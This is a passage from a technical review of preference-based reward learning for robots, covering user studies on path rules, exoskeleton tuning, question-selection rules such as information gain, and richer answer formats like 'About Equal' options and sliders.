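The participants were beginners with this tool and this map. Twenty-one had never used the system, and ten had used it once, for example in a pilot. Twenty-four belonged to the University of Waterloo's engineering faculty, and six had some background in robot motion or urban planning, so most were not typical members of the public. Wilde and colleagues hoped to later recruit people who work in industrial facilities.

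Each session took about an hour. Participants practised on a smaller map, drew their rules, and then answered up to 20 comparisons. For each comparison, the screen showed two paths on the map, how long each took, and which prohibitions each broke. The number of rules ranged from 10 to 38, with an average of 21.

All but one of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. On average, they accepted the new path in 44% of the comparisons and preferred some alternative to the original path on 62% of the trips they were asked about. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept alternatives on a larger share of trips (rank correlation 0.51).

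Wilde and colleagues measured how much each person's rules slowed the robot by dividing its average trip duration under those rules by its average with no rules. This ratio fell from 1.81 before the comparisons to 1.55 afterwards, a 14% improvement. The original rules made trips 81% longer, and the comparisons removed about a third of that extra time. The standard deviation between participants also fell, from 0.43 to 0.22. Both changes were statistically significant.

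The people whose rules slowed the robot most gained the most. The correlation between a person's starting ratio and the change in it was −0.88, but this mostly repeats the previous result. If the standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.22, the correlation has to be about −0.86 or stronger, however the individual ratios change. The program's choice of questions also favours large gains for these people, because it looks for the trips where breaking a rule saves the most time.

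First-time users gained more from the comparisons than repeat users. Typical starting ratios were similar in the two groups, but the first-timers' ratios spread further towards the worse end, and the comparisons removed much of that difference. First-timers with more rules accepted more alternatives, but repeat users showed no such link. Wilde and colleagues conclude that repeat users better understood what their rules would do. They could plausibly have learned this from a single earlier session, but the study had only ten repeat users and did not assign people to the groups at random.

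### When an answer contradicts an earlier one

The program treats every answer as correct, so if a user accepted the shortcut on trip A (w ≤ 30) and later refused the one on trip B (w ≥ 50), no weight would fit both answers. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that conflicted in this way, and the program can't recover because it has no way to determine which answer to drop.

At least four participants contradicted themselves, but the program can't detect every inconsistency. If someone refuses the shortcut on trip A by mistake, the program discards the low weights and never asks the question again, so the error goes unnoticed. Only a refusal can produce a detectable contradiction, because every alternative the program offers is the best path under some weights that fit all the earlier answers, and accepting it leaves at least those weights possible. If the program worked as described,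 all four participants must have turned down a path that their previous answers implied they would accept. Someone who grew more lenient during the session would have looked consistent.

The contradictions may reflect sensible judgments rather than errors. A person might allow the robot into an area on one trip and refuse on another because the second path passes a busier spot. The cost formula applies the same weight to every stretch of the area, so it would treat these answers as incompatible.

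Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) had by then replaced the error-free assumption with a belief over groups of equivalent weights in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, though they tested it only in simulation. Wilde (2020) gives a simple version in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, where every answer is correct with the same probability, regardless of the difference in cost. For the person who accepted on A and refused on B, there are three possible ranges of w, and the robot starts with an equal belief in each. If each answer has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the ranges below 30 and above 50 each end up with a belief of 0.47, because each requires one wrong answer. The range between 30 and 50 requires both answers to be wrong and ends up with 0.05.

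The Bradley-Terry model leads to the opposite conclusion. If w is 40, both answers are wrong by only ten seconds, and under that model, errors are most likely when the options are nearly tied. So 40 is the most likely weight for any β above zero. The same two answers can therefore mean that the person holds one of two extreme views or that they are somewhere in the middle, depending on the robot's model of how people make mistakes.

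In Wilde's simulations, when teachers answered 10% of questions wrongly, belief in the correct group of weights reached 0.6 within 30 questions in 80% of trials. When they answered 20% wrongly, the method converged in only 42% of trials. The model tolerates errors but assumes that the person's weights stay fixed.

### Did people correct their rules or follow the robot's lead?

The trips may have been faster because participants saw for the first time how much time their rules added, and gave up those that weren't worth the delay. Almost half of them said during the comparisons that they wanted to change their rules, which suggests that they had learned something about the consequences. The comparisons could only change how much a rule counted, so participants couldn't move a badly placed road or add a rule they had forgotten. Wilde suggests letting people edit their rules at this stage.

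Participants' ratings of their own rules fit this explanation only loosely. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the session. After the comparisons, people whose drawings produced more constraints tended to give themselves lower ratings (a rank correlation of −0.65), which Wilde and colleagues interpret as a sign that these participants had come to understand the impact of their constraints. But Wilde and colleagues report the correlation only for that rating, so these participants may have been just as critical of their rules before the first question. Blidaru (2019), in *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*, concludes from both studies that inexperienced users generally have difficulty judging their own performance.

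Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting the program's treatment of rules as absolute, rather than from correcting participants' mistakes. The instructions described the rules as "meant to guide the robot's behaviour", and participants never said that any of them was absolute. But the starting ratio of 1.81 is based on the robot obeying every rule wherever it can. Someone who would have allowed a 30-second shortcut from the beginning therefore counts as having improved their rules, even though their wishes and knowledge stayed the same.

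The other possibility is that the questions changed what people wanted, since answering 20 questions about travel time may make someone care more about it. Every comparison displayed the two travel times, and the program kept proposing paths that saved as much time as possible. It never proposed adding a rule that would slow the trip. The screen listed the prohibitions a path broke but not the preferred roads it failed to use, so a path that ignored a preferred road could look faster with no drawback. Participants also didn't see how predictable the robot would be, although predictability is one reason to give it rules. Wilde and colleagues measured this by how freely the robot could choose its direction at each point on the map, compared with a map without rules. The value rose from 0.88 to 0.91, so the robot became slightly less predictable.

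If participants were being steered, they often resisted. They rejected the new path more often than they accepted it, and even the revised rules made trips 55% longer than no rules at all. The 55% figure is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the program deliberately ends with the highest weights it can and had at most 20 answers to work with. Some choices may also have been reluctant, since participants were occasionally frustrated at having to pick a path when they disliked something in both. Wilde's 2021 study tried to reduce this limitation of plain choices with a slider.

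The fall in variation between participants fits both explanations, because people's rules should become more similar whether they discover the same facts about travel times or respond to the same pressure to save time. The contradictions don't distinguish between the explanations either, since the method can't detect someone becoming more lenient.

Other parts of the session may have provided more useful evidence. Participants rated how acceptable both paths were at every comparison and explained every third choice. If their ratings of similar shortcuts rose over the session, that would suggest their preferences had changed, although learning about travel times could also explain the rise. At the end, participants drove the robot by hand, with no alternative path suggested, and could break their own rules. The paper reports how well participants thought, after this drive, they had specified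 the robot's behaviour, but not which rules they broke.

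## Naive and knowledgeable wearers of robotic exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn on the body, with motors that help move the joints. Wearers judge it by how walking feels, and their preferences can change as they get used to it. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (2022), Kim Ingraham, David Remy and Elliott Rouse compared newcomers with people who already knew about exoskeletons. Their participants adjusted the device themselves. In most of the other studies covered here, wearers compared two settings at a time, and each of those studies had at most eight participants.

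### Twelve newcomers and twelve people who knew the technology

The 24 participants walked on a treadmill with a powered exoskeleton on each ankle and a touch screen that showed a blank grid. Touching a point on the grid set both the peak torque (the strongest turning force the motor applied during a step) and its timing within the step. The researchers asked participants to find the setting they liked best, without telling them what they were adjusting. The newcomers took about one minute and 45 seconds on average to find it, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

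The researchers then wiped the screen, shuffled the position and orientation of the settings, and had participants search again. All of them found their preferred setting again, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022). Since the grid had changed, they must have recognised the setting by feel rather than remembered where it was.

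Nobody chose the maximum torque, so the device's limit didn't cap the wearers' preferences. They were also unrelated to height or weight, which experts often use to tune exoskeletons.

The knowledgeable group preferred much more assistance than the newcomers, and the newcomers came to prefer more as they gained experience. The University of Michigan describes the knowledgeable group as experienced with exoskeletons, but Exoskeleton Report says it included people who had heard of the technology and never worn it. Exoskeleton Report suggests that even a little knowledge made people more comfortable with strong forces. That is plausible, but people interested in exoskeletons may have liked strong assistance more to begin with.

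The change among the newcomers is better evidence that exposure matters, because it compares people with themselves. But someone who has been walking on a treadmill for a while may want more help because they are tired. Testing newcomers again after a day's rest would help separate the two explanations.

Either way, the groups had different preferences, but this doesn't mean that the newcomers expressed theirs less reliably. A robot that treated a newcomer's answers as noisier versions of an expert's would learn a torque that was too high for the newcomer.

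### Choosing between gaits in pairs

For *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues asked three able-bodied people to compare gaits, or walking patterns, while wearing Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the legs without any effort from the wearer. A program chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Each person completed 20 trials and compared each gait with the one before, because people had trouble remembering more than two. They could also report no preference or suggest a longer or shorter step, which the program recorded as better than the one they had just tried.

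The program assumes that a wearer's impression of a gait is its true reward plus a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This gives

P(person picks A) = Φ([R(A) − R(B)] / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below the number in brackets. A Gaussian process represents R. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a small σ playing the part of a large β, but it treats large mistakes as much rarer. Suppose both models give a 12% chance of error at some gap in reward. At four times that gap, the chance is about one in 3,000 under the Bradley-Terry model and one in 800,000 under the bell curve. One careless answer about two very different gaits can therefore do more damage to the bell-curve model.

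Tucker and colleagues fixed σ in advance at a value that implies an error rate of only 0.6% when the rewards of two gaits differ by one standard deviation of the program's starting assumptions. They did not measure how often wearers made errors.

After the 20 trials, each wearer tried three more gaits in random order: the one with the highest learned reward, one with an average reward, and the one with the lowest. All three wearers ranked them in the order the program predicted, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening if they were guessing. This is good evidence that the learned reward distinguished comfortable step lengths from uncomfortable ones. It doesn't show how often the program would predict new comparisons correctly, since many of those would be between gaits that are harder to tell apart. A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton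 Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), extended the method to more gait parameters by searching along one line through the possible settings at a time.

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, did test predictions on held-out answers. They wanted to learn a wearer's opinion of the whole range of gaits, not just find the best one. Their three able-bodied participants also used Atalante, and one had never worn it before. The program varied step length, step duration and two tilts of the pelvis, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. Each person walked 40 of them, 30 for training and 10 for validation, without knowing when the validation began. They labelled every gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could also compare it with the previous one.

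The program used the Bradley-Terry model's S-shaped curve for both kinds of answer, because that curve worked better than the bell curve. The researchers again fixed the noise levels in advance. In their simulations, they made the category labels noisier than the comparisons, since wearers have to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently.

Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own, but this is an easy standard to meet. A program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad", and Li and colleagues left out gaits they expected to be very bad. They list the high noise in the labels as a limitation, and suggest that it may depend on the wearer's experience and the order of the gaits.

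They also estimated how much each gait parameter influenced the learned reward. Step duration and sideways tilt mattered most for the two experienced wearers. Forward tilt mattered most for the newcomer, scoring 0.45, while no other parameter scored above 0.23. With only one newcomer, the effect of inexperience can't be separated from personal taste, though it makes sense that someone new to the device would worry about tipping forward.

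### Follow-ups with hip and ankle exoskeletons

Rouse's group later switched from having wearers tune the assistance themselves to having them compare pairs of assistance profiles. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes a method in which the program uses earlier data to pick two profiles, the wearer chooses one, and the program offers another to compare with the chosen one.

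Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, learned a reward from only 12 comparisons per person. Eight healthy people first walked for ten minutes with a standard setting. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with each of two torque profiles, with a five-second break in between. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as peak torque and its timing, and the program used the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

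Afterwards, participants compared their learned profile with altered versions of it. Most participants consistently chose the learned one, but four of the eight did not when the rise time (how long the torque takes to build up) was altered. Ramella and colleagues think people are less sensitive to rise time once the peaks suit them. If so, these four liked the two profiles almost equally, and the learning did not fail. But 12 comparisons may also have been too few to learn a weak preference.

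The linear reward may also be part of the problem, because a weighted sum can't describe someone who likes a medium torque best. The Michigan participants, who never chose the maximum, seem to have had such preferences. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge the linear reward as a limitation.

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process instead, with the bell-curve formula and σ fixed at 0.1. Its five participants already knew the hip exoskeleton from earlier studies. They answered 20 comparisons per run, with two runs at each of three walking speeds. If a wearer had no preference, the program recorded one vote for each option.

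In validation, participants chose the learned profile over a random one 90.7% of the time. They did so less often when the two profiles were similar, as either answer model would predict. The result shows that the method finds good settings, but a good generic profile would also beat random ones, so it doesn't show that the settings are personal. To test this, each wearer could compare their own profile with another participant's.

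In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also studied self-tuning, with 11 people who had never walked with an exoskeleton. The participants used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of the hip assistance until they were satisfied, which took 10.9 minutes on average. The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. Some of that variation may come from how they searched, because they changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases and each person explored only about half of the range that the group covered. Each person tuned the assistance only once, so the study couldn't measure how much one person's preferred timings would vary between searches.

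None of these studies shows whether newcomers give noisier comparisons than experienced wearers. The pairwise studies set the noise level in advance instead of estimating it for each person, and only Li and colleagues' three participants clearly differed in experience.

### Why drift is different from noise

The newcomers in the Michigan study came to prefer more assistance during the experiment. If they had been answering comparison questions, some of their later answers would have contradicted earlier ones, even though every answer was right when they gave it. This drift is a change in the preference itself, so a low β is the wrong remedy.

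Suppose a wearer's ideal peak torque is 4 newton-metres (Nm) in her first session and 8 Nm a few sessions later. She always prefers the setting closer to her current ideal, and the program asks the same three questions in both sessions.

| Choice | First session | Later session | Reward fitted to all six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 Nm | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 or 8 Nm | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 or 8 Nm | 4 | 8 | tie |

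The program assumes that the wearer has one fixed ideal torque and that reward falls with the square of the distance from it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal that best fits all six of her answers is then 6 Nm, for any positive β. But she chose 4 Nm over 6 Nm in the first session and 8 Nm over 6 Nm in the later one. The fitted reward matches only one of her three answers in each session.

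If the program also estimates β, the best-fitting value is 0, because she has answered every question once each way. The program would then treat her answers as guesses, although she never made a mistake. If β stays fixed and she answers the same questions more often in both sessions, the estimate only narrows around 6 Nm. If her ideal were constant and her answers had ordinary noise, extra answers would bring the estimate closer to that ideal.

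Researchers can distinguish a noisy labeller from one whose preferences are drifting by when she contradicts herself. A noisy labeller is as likely to contradict herself after a minute as after a week, while a drifting one gives the same answer after a minute but a different one later, and her changes all go in the same direction. Researchers could therefore repeat some comparisons straight away and others days later. A program could also give old answers less weight. In the example, the later answers alone correctly put the ideal above 7 Nm. But if the wearer's preferences haven't changed, the program would be discounting good evidence.

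How quickly to discount old answers depends on how fast people adapt, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which wearers' energy use stopped falling after about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days. Young, Gannon and Ferris (2017) found in *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* that people adapted to a hip exoskeleton in less than five minutes and then changed little. Both findings concern how people walked. Their preferences may change differently, since some of Young and colleagues' participants preferred the controller with which they used more energy.

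A wearer's answers can also drift while what they want stays the same. Ramella and colleagues found that people chose profiles in which the motors resisted their movement less, relative to how much they helped. Whether a motor helps or resists depends on how the hip is moving, so the same settings can feel different once someone's walk has changed. In *Exploring effects of exoskeleton control parameters on human gait features* (2026), Villancio-Wolter and Ingraham reanalysed data from an earlier experiment and found that models of how people walked with given settings all improved when they accounted for the person and the day of training. A reward defined on the settings alone would have to change over time to describe a person who always wants the motors not to resist their movement.

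Drift may have affected Li and colleagues' validation as well. The ten validation gaits came last, so a change in preference would have looked like a wrong prediction. The newcomer's idea of a "good" gait could also have shifted after trying more gaits, even if the order of preference stayed the same. Comparing consecutive gaits would avoid the second problem but not the first.

### Feeling a movement and watching one

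These results don't carry over directly to people who judge a robot from videos. Wearers feel contact forces, which a video can't show, but they can't see two options side by side or replay them. Ramella and colleagues kept each trial to 20 seconds partly so that people wouldn't forget the first profile before trying the second. Wearers also alter the movement as they get used to the exoskeleton, whereas video labellers may change their minds as they learn about the robot but don't affect how it moves.

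Self-tuning also produces a different kind of data from comparisons. A wearer who selects a bad setting by mistake can move on before confirming a choice, so the mistake never appears in the result, whereas a mistaken answer to a comparison becomes a label error. How consistently wearers return to roughly the same point on a grid therefore can't be converted into a percentage of matching answers. The chosen point also shows which setting a person likes best but not how much worse the others are, so it doesn't determine a reward function. A researcher could treat the final setting as preferred to every other setting tried, which would give about 30 comparisons for a typical participant in Schäfer and colleagues' study. But the participant never answered those comparisons directly, and may have left some settings after a few steps without forming a clear opinion.

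The participants were also able-bodied, whereas Atalante is for people with paralysis. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions about gait preferences will require experiments with these users. Some of them may have little sensation in their legs, so they might judge a gait more by balance and upper-body movement than the participants did.

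## Questions that are too hard to answer

An exoskeleton wearer who feels no difference between two torque profiles can only guess which is better. Many robots choose which questions to ask, so some of the noise in people's answers depends on the selection rule. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compared two such rules. One, volume removal, was popular at the time, even though it gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories.

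### How identical trajectories get the top score

The volume removed is the belief lost when the program multiplies by the probability of the person's answer, before it rescales the results to add up to 1. The program picks the question Q with the largest expected loss:

volume removed = E_q E_w [1 − P(q | Q, w)].

Here q is the answer, and E stands for an average, taken over the answers the robot expects and over the weights w in its current belief. With two trajectories, the formula simplifies to

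1 − p_A² − p_B²,

where p_A is the probability of answer A, averaged over the belief, and p_B is the same for B. The highest possible value is 0.5, when both probabilities are one half. The program therefore looks for questions whose answers it can't predict.

The robot can't predict the answer when the person has to guess. If the two trajectories are identical, for example, each answer has a probability of one half under every weight vector. The volume removed is then 0.5, the maximum, even though the answer carries no information about w. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer would be sensible if people never made errors, because half the belief would then favour A and half would favour B, so either answer would rule out half of it.

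In the coffee example, the robot again starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of the two candidates, and β is 1.

| Question | P(first) if only the person counts | P(first) if only the laptop counts | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Near-tie (rewards differ by 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.002 bits |
| A or an identical copy of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
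| One trajectory better by 2 on both features | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 |

After an answer about the identical pair, the belief in each candidate drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and rescaling returns both to 0.5. If the person picks A over B, the total belief drops by the same amount, but unevenly, leaving 0.44 for one candidate and 0.06 for the other. Rescaling turns these into 0.88 and 0.12.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the search. The program often finds a question that scores higher than similar ones but not highest overall, and such questions can be informative. A more thorough search could therefore produce worse questions.

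Information gain, the other rule, subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

information gain = H(q | Q) − E_w H(q | Q, w).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. H(q | Q) measures how uncertain the robot's prediction of the person's answer is. The term after the minus sign measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. The best questions are those the robot can't predict the answer to but the person can answer easily. Identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. In the example, it would take more than 250 answers about near-ties to match one answer about A and B.

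Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal. The 2019 paper also included a proof that choosing one question at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence, but in the later journal version, Bıyık and colleagues say there is no such guarantee. Volume removal does have this guarantee, but only for the amount of volume removed, which asking about two identical trajectories also maximizes.

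The program's estimate of how easy a question is also depends on the assumed model of the person. At β = 10, the near-tie in the table would be worth 0.16 bits instead of 0.002, so a program that overestimates people's reliability will ask them harder questions. The model also assumes that people notice every feature. The program can therefore classify two trajectories that differ mainly in contact force as an easy choice, although many labellers in the FARPLS study had overlooked contact force. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the model of the person limits their method.

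### Driving, tossing and reaching

In simulations with 100 random rewards per task, information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks. The simulated teachers also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. But they gave only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen pairs, so much of the difference in difficulty seems to come from volume removal asking unusually hard questions.

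Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules with people. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve taught a physical Fetch robot to reach for a goal past an obstacle. In each task, participants answered 30 comparisons, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They had to choose one of the two trajectories each time. After each comparison, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it had been to choose, and said whether they could tell the trajectories apart.

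| Result in favour of information gain | Driving | Tossing | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices rated easier | p < .005 | p < .005 | p < .005 |
| Fewer pairs that looked the same | p < .05 | p < .005 | not significant |
| Final movement preferred | p < .05 | p < .05 | not tested |

Volume removal produced several questions in which participants could not tell the trajectories apart, though the trajectories were not necessarily identical. Information gain largely avoided this problem. The paper plots the average ratings and counts but does not give their values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

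After the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two movements, each optimized for the reward learned from one set of 15 answers, and rated which fitted their preferences better. They favoured the movement learned from questions chosen by information gain. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of questions affects the learned reward, although it rests on one pair of movements per person and task. The Fetch robot was left out of this comparison because it had too many possible movements for the researchers to compute the best one in reasonable time.

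The user study did not test randomly chosen questions. In the simulations, these avoided wrong answers almost as well as questions chosen by information gain, so people might have found them about as easy to answer. The result is therefore strong evidence against volume removal but weaker evidence for information gain.

### Slow and puzzling questions

An earlier study also collected complaints about questions chosen by volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) had 15 people train a physical Fetch robot with two systems. One system used five demonstrations, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants preferred the system with comparisons (p = .02) but did not rate it as significantly easier (p = .30), even though many had struggled with the controls for the demonstrations.

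Participants' comments suggest why. Several people complained about the wait, as the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes over 15 questions. One participant was unsure what the questions meant and wanted the system to point out, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better.

In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues treat that comment as a sign that volume removal produces very difficult questions. That may be right, but the participant wanted to know what to look for and didn't say that the trajectories looked alike. A robot that uses information gain doesn't tell people what to look for either.

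The waiting is easier to fix. For their comparison of the two rules, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and had the program search only among those. They also proposed giving each question a penalty, which the program subtracts from its information gain. The robot stops asking when every remaining question has a penalty larger than its information gain. The penalty can reflect the time a person needs, or it can be lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a person's time. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the penalty on 100 simulated teachers and tested the stopping rule on 100 others, but not on people.

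### What an "About Equal" answer tells the robot

A better choice of questions reduces the number of near-ties but doesn't eliminate them. The "About Equal" answer gives people an alternative to guessing. If δ is the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive, the model becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B),

with P(B) defined like P(A). When δ = 0, the extra answer has zero probability and the formula is the usual Bradley-Terry model.

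In the coffee example, a labeller who cares only about distance from the person and is forced to choose picks A 88% of the time and wrongly picks B 12% of the time. If the labeller can also answer "About Equal", and δ is set to 1, as Bıyık and colleagues did, they pick A 73% of the time, "About Equal" 22% of the time and B 5% of the time. Some correct answers are lost along with the wrong ones, but the question's information gain rises from 0.47 to 0.52 bits.

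An "About Equal" answer is also evidence about the labeller's reward. Suppose the robot considers a third candidate, a labeller who weights both distances at 0.5 and so gives A and B the same reward, and starts with a belief of one third in each candidate. A forced choice of A raises the belief in the "person" candidate and lowers it in the "laptop" candidate, but leaves the belief in the balanced candidate at 0.33. An "About Equal" answer raises that belief to 0.51. The exoskeleton study by Liu and colleagues recorded "no preference" as one vote for each option, a simpler method with much the same effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two opposite votes would raise the belief in the balanced candidate to 0.54.

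With the extra answer, volume removal no longer gives a pair of identical trajectories the top score, but the pair still comes close. With δ = 1, an identical pair removes a volume of 0.64, compared with 0.65 for A or B and a maximum of 0.67.

In the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, the third answer, "About Equal", reduced the number of wrong answers under both rules. To find out whether the "About Equal" answers themselves helped, they reran the simulations and discarded those answers. Learning became slower in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, but hardly changed in a fourth, more abstract one. The option also helped when each simulated teacher had a different δ that the program didn't know.

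Participants in the user studies had to pick a trajectory every time, so this evidence doesn't show how people would use an "About Equal" option. A bored labeller might press it to finish sooner, and the program would then infer that the trajectories were equally good. A slider is a finer version of this option that lets people say how strongly they prefer one trajectory.

### Questions that hide the robot's progress

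Choosing questions by information gain can also make a robot look as if it isn't learning. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix this, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the cause. The program gains the most information from comparing trajectories that its current estimate of the weights scores equally, because the answer breaks the tie. It also favours trajectories that differ as much as possible, so that people can tell them apart. Average movements can differ from each other more than the best ones can. The robot therefore keeps showing movements that the person finds mediocre, even as its estimate approaches the person's true weights.

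As an alternative, Dennler and colleagues considered CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a search method that draws random movements around a current best guess. After each ranking, it moves the guess towards the movements the person liked. The movements improve over time, but they are often so similar that people have trouble ranking them. Dennler and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in CMA-ES-IG, which draws many movements the same way and then shows the person a few that are quite different from each other.

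The researchers compared the three methods on 14 people aged 19 to 32. Each person taught a JACO robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a social robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. They used a different method for each object and for each emotion, in an order that varied between people. Participants ranked three movements at a time. The program treated a ranking as two choices, the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. After five minutes with each method, participants rated how easy the robot was to teach and how much it had changed and improved because of them.

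| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| People: robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| People: overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |
| Simulated: cosine similarity, 8 features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Simulated: cosine similarity, 32 features | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Simulated: reward of movements shown, 8 features | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

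The simulated values are averages over 30 rankings by each of 100 simulated teachers. With eight features, all three methods learned the weights about equally well, but the movements that information gain showed the teachers were no better than average throughout. With 32 features, information gain also learned less.

People rated CMA-ES-IG as significantly more adaptive than information gain and ranked it higher overall (both p = .009), but the two did not differ significantly in ease. CMA-ES-IG also beat plain CMA-ES on all three measures. If the p-values aren't already corrected for the three comparisons per measure, only its advantage in ease over plain CMA-ES (p = .016) would hold up, and only barely.

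Dennler and colleagues did not measure how accurately the robots learned what these 14 people wanted. The arm's movements had four features and Blossom's gestures had six, so the closest evidence is the simulation with eight features, in which there was almost no difference in accuracy. The participants' sense that the robot was improving therefore probably came from the movements they saw, not from how much the robot had learned. They also had only five minutes to judge, enough for at most 11 rankings of the arm's nine-second movements if they watched each movement once.

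Participants could also press a button at any time to see the movement the robot currently rated best. Anyone who pressed it could have noticed progress even with information gain, but the paper doesn't report how often people did so. A robot that uses information gain could show its current best movement every few questions, which might be a simpler remedy than changing how it chooses them.

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a related problem, in which an informative question misleads the person about what the robot has learned. In their example, a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. A very informative question might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't. The person would conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. The paper's remedy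 is to add a second score to information gain. This score is high when the trajectories vary only in the features the robot is unsure about.

In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three questions that Habibian and colleagues had chosen using only that second score. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each of three preferences, and correctly identified the ones it was unsure about (p < .001). The survey confirms that people treat a robot's questions as clues to what it knows. It did not include purely informative questions, but in other experiments, including simulations and in-person studies, Habibian and colleagues found that such questions revealed no more to people about the robot's learning than random ones did. The survey also did not test whether people who misjudge the robot give worse answers.

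### Easier questions or fewer errors?

None of the user studies here that compared ways of choosing questions measured how often people answered wrongly. Bıyık and colleagues asked participants whether the choices were easy and whether the pairs looked different, and Dennler and colleagues asked about ease and adaptation. Participants in both studies answered by their own preferences, so the researchers could not count wrong answers, and neither study reports whether participants gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

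The counts of wrong answers all come from simulated teachers. These teachers make fewer errors when the rewards are further apart because the researchers programmed them to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Habibian and colleagues' measure of difficulty, the share of questions to which a simulated teacher answered "I don't know", also depends on how the teacher was programmed. Simulations can show what follows if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

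How easy labellers rate a question doesn't reliably show whether they answered it correctly, because a labeller who misses a detail may find the choice very easy and still get it wrong.

Better questions led to better final movements in the driving and tossing tasks, but fewer errors are only one possible reason. A pair that looks identical wastes a question even though neither answer is a mistake. If four of the 15 questions from volume removal were like this, the robot in effect learned from only 11 answers. A larger number of useful answers could then explain the better movements, even if people were equally accurate on all the other pairs.

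To separate the two explanations, researchers could assign participants a reward, as the *CRED* study did, and count the label errors on questions from each rule. They would also need to record how far apart the two trajectories were in reward, because a robot could get almost perfect answers by always pairing a sensible movement with a terrible one, yet learn almost nothing from them.

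## Sliders, feature questions and language instead of a plain choice

A choice between two trajectories gives the robot at most one bit of information, however well the program picks the pair. People usually know more than that, such as how strongly they prefer one trajectory, and they can often say why. Several studies therefore let people give richer answers and tested whether the robot learned more from them.

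### How the robot reads a slider

In 2021, Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice with a slider. A value of 1 means a strong preference for trajectory A, −1 a strong preference for B, and 0 no preference. In their model, a person who makes no errors puts the slider at

s = [R(A) − R(B)] / (α · G),

or at the nearest end if the result falls outside the range from −1 to 1. G is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories the robot can show. The saturation point α is the share of G at which the person already pushes the slider to the end.

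Suppose the coffee robot has three trajectories. As before, A scores 3 on distance from the person and 1 on distance from the laptop, and B scores 1 and 3. C passes right next to both and scores 0 on each. A labeller compares A with B and sets the slider to 0.5 in favour of A. A plain choice of A would show only that distance from the person matters at least as much as distance from the laptop. If α = 1, the slider answer shows that it matters exactly five times as much. If α = 0.5, the same answer means it matters only 1.8 times as much, because this labeller uses large slider values for modest preferences.

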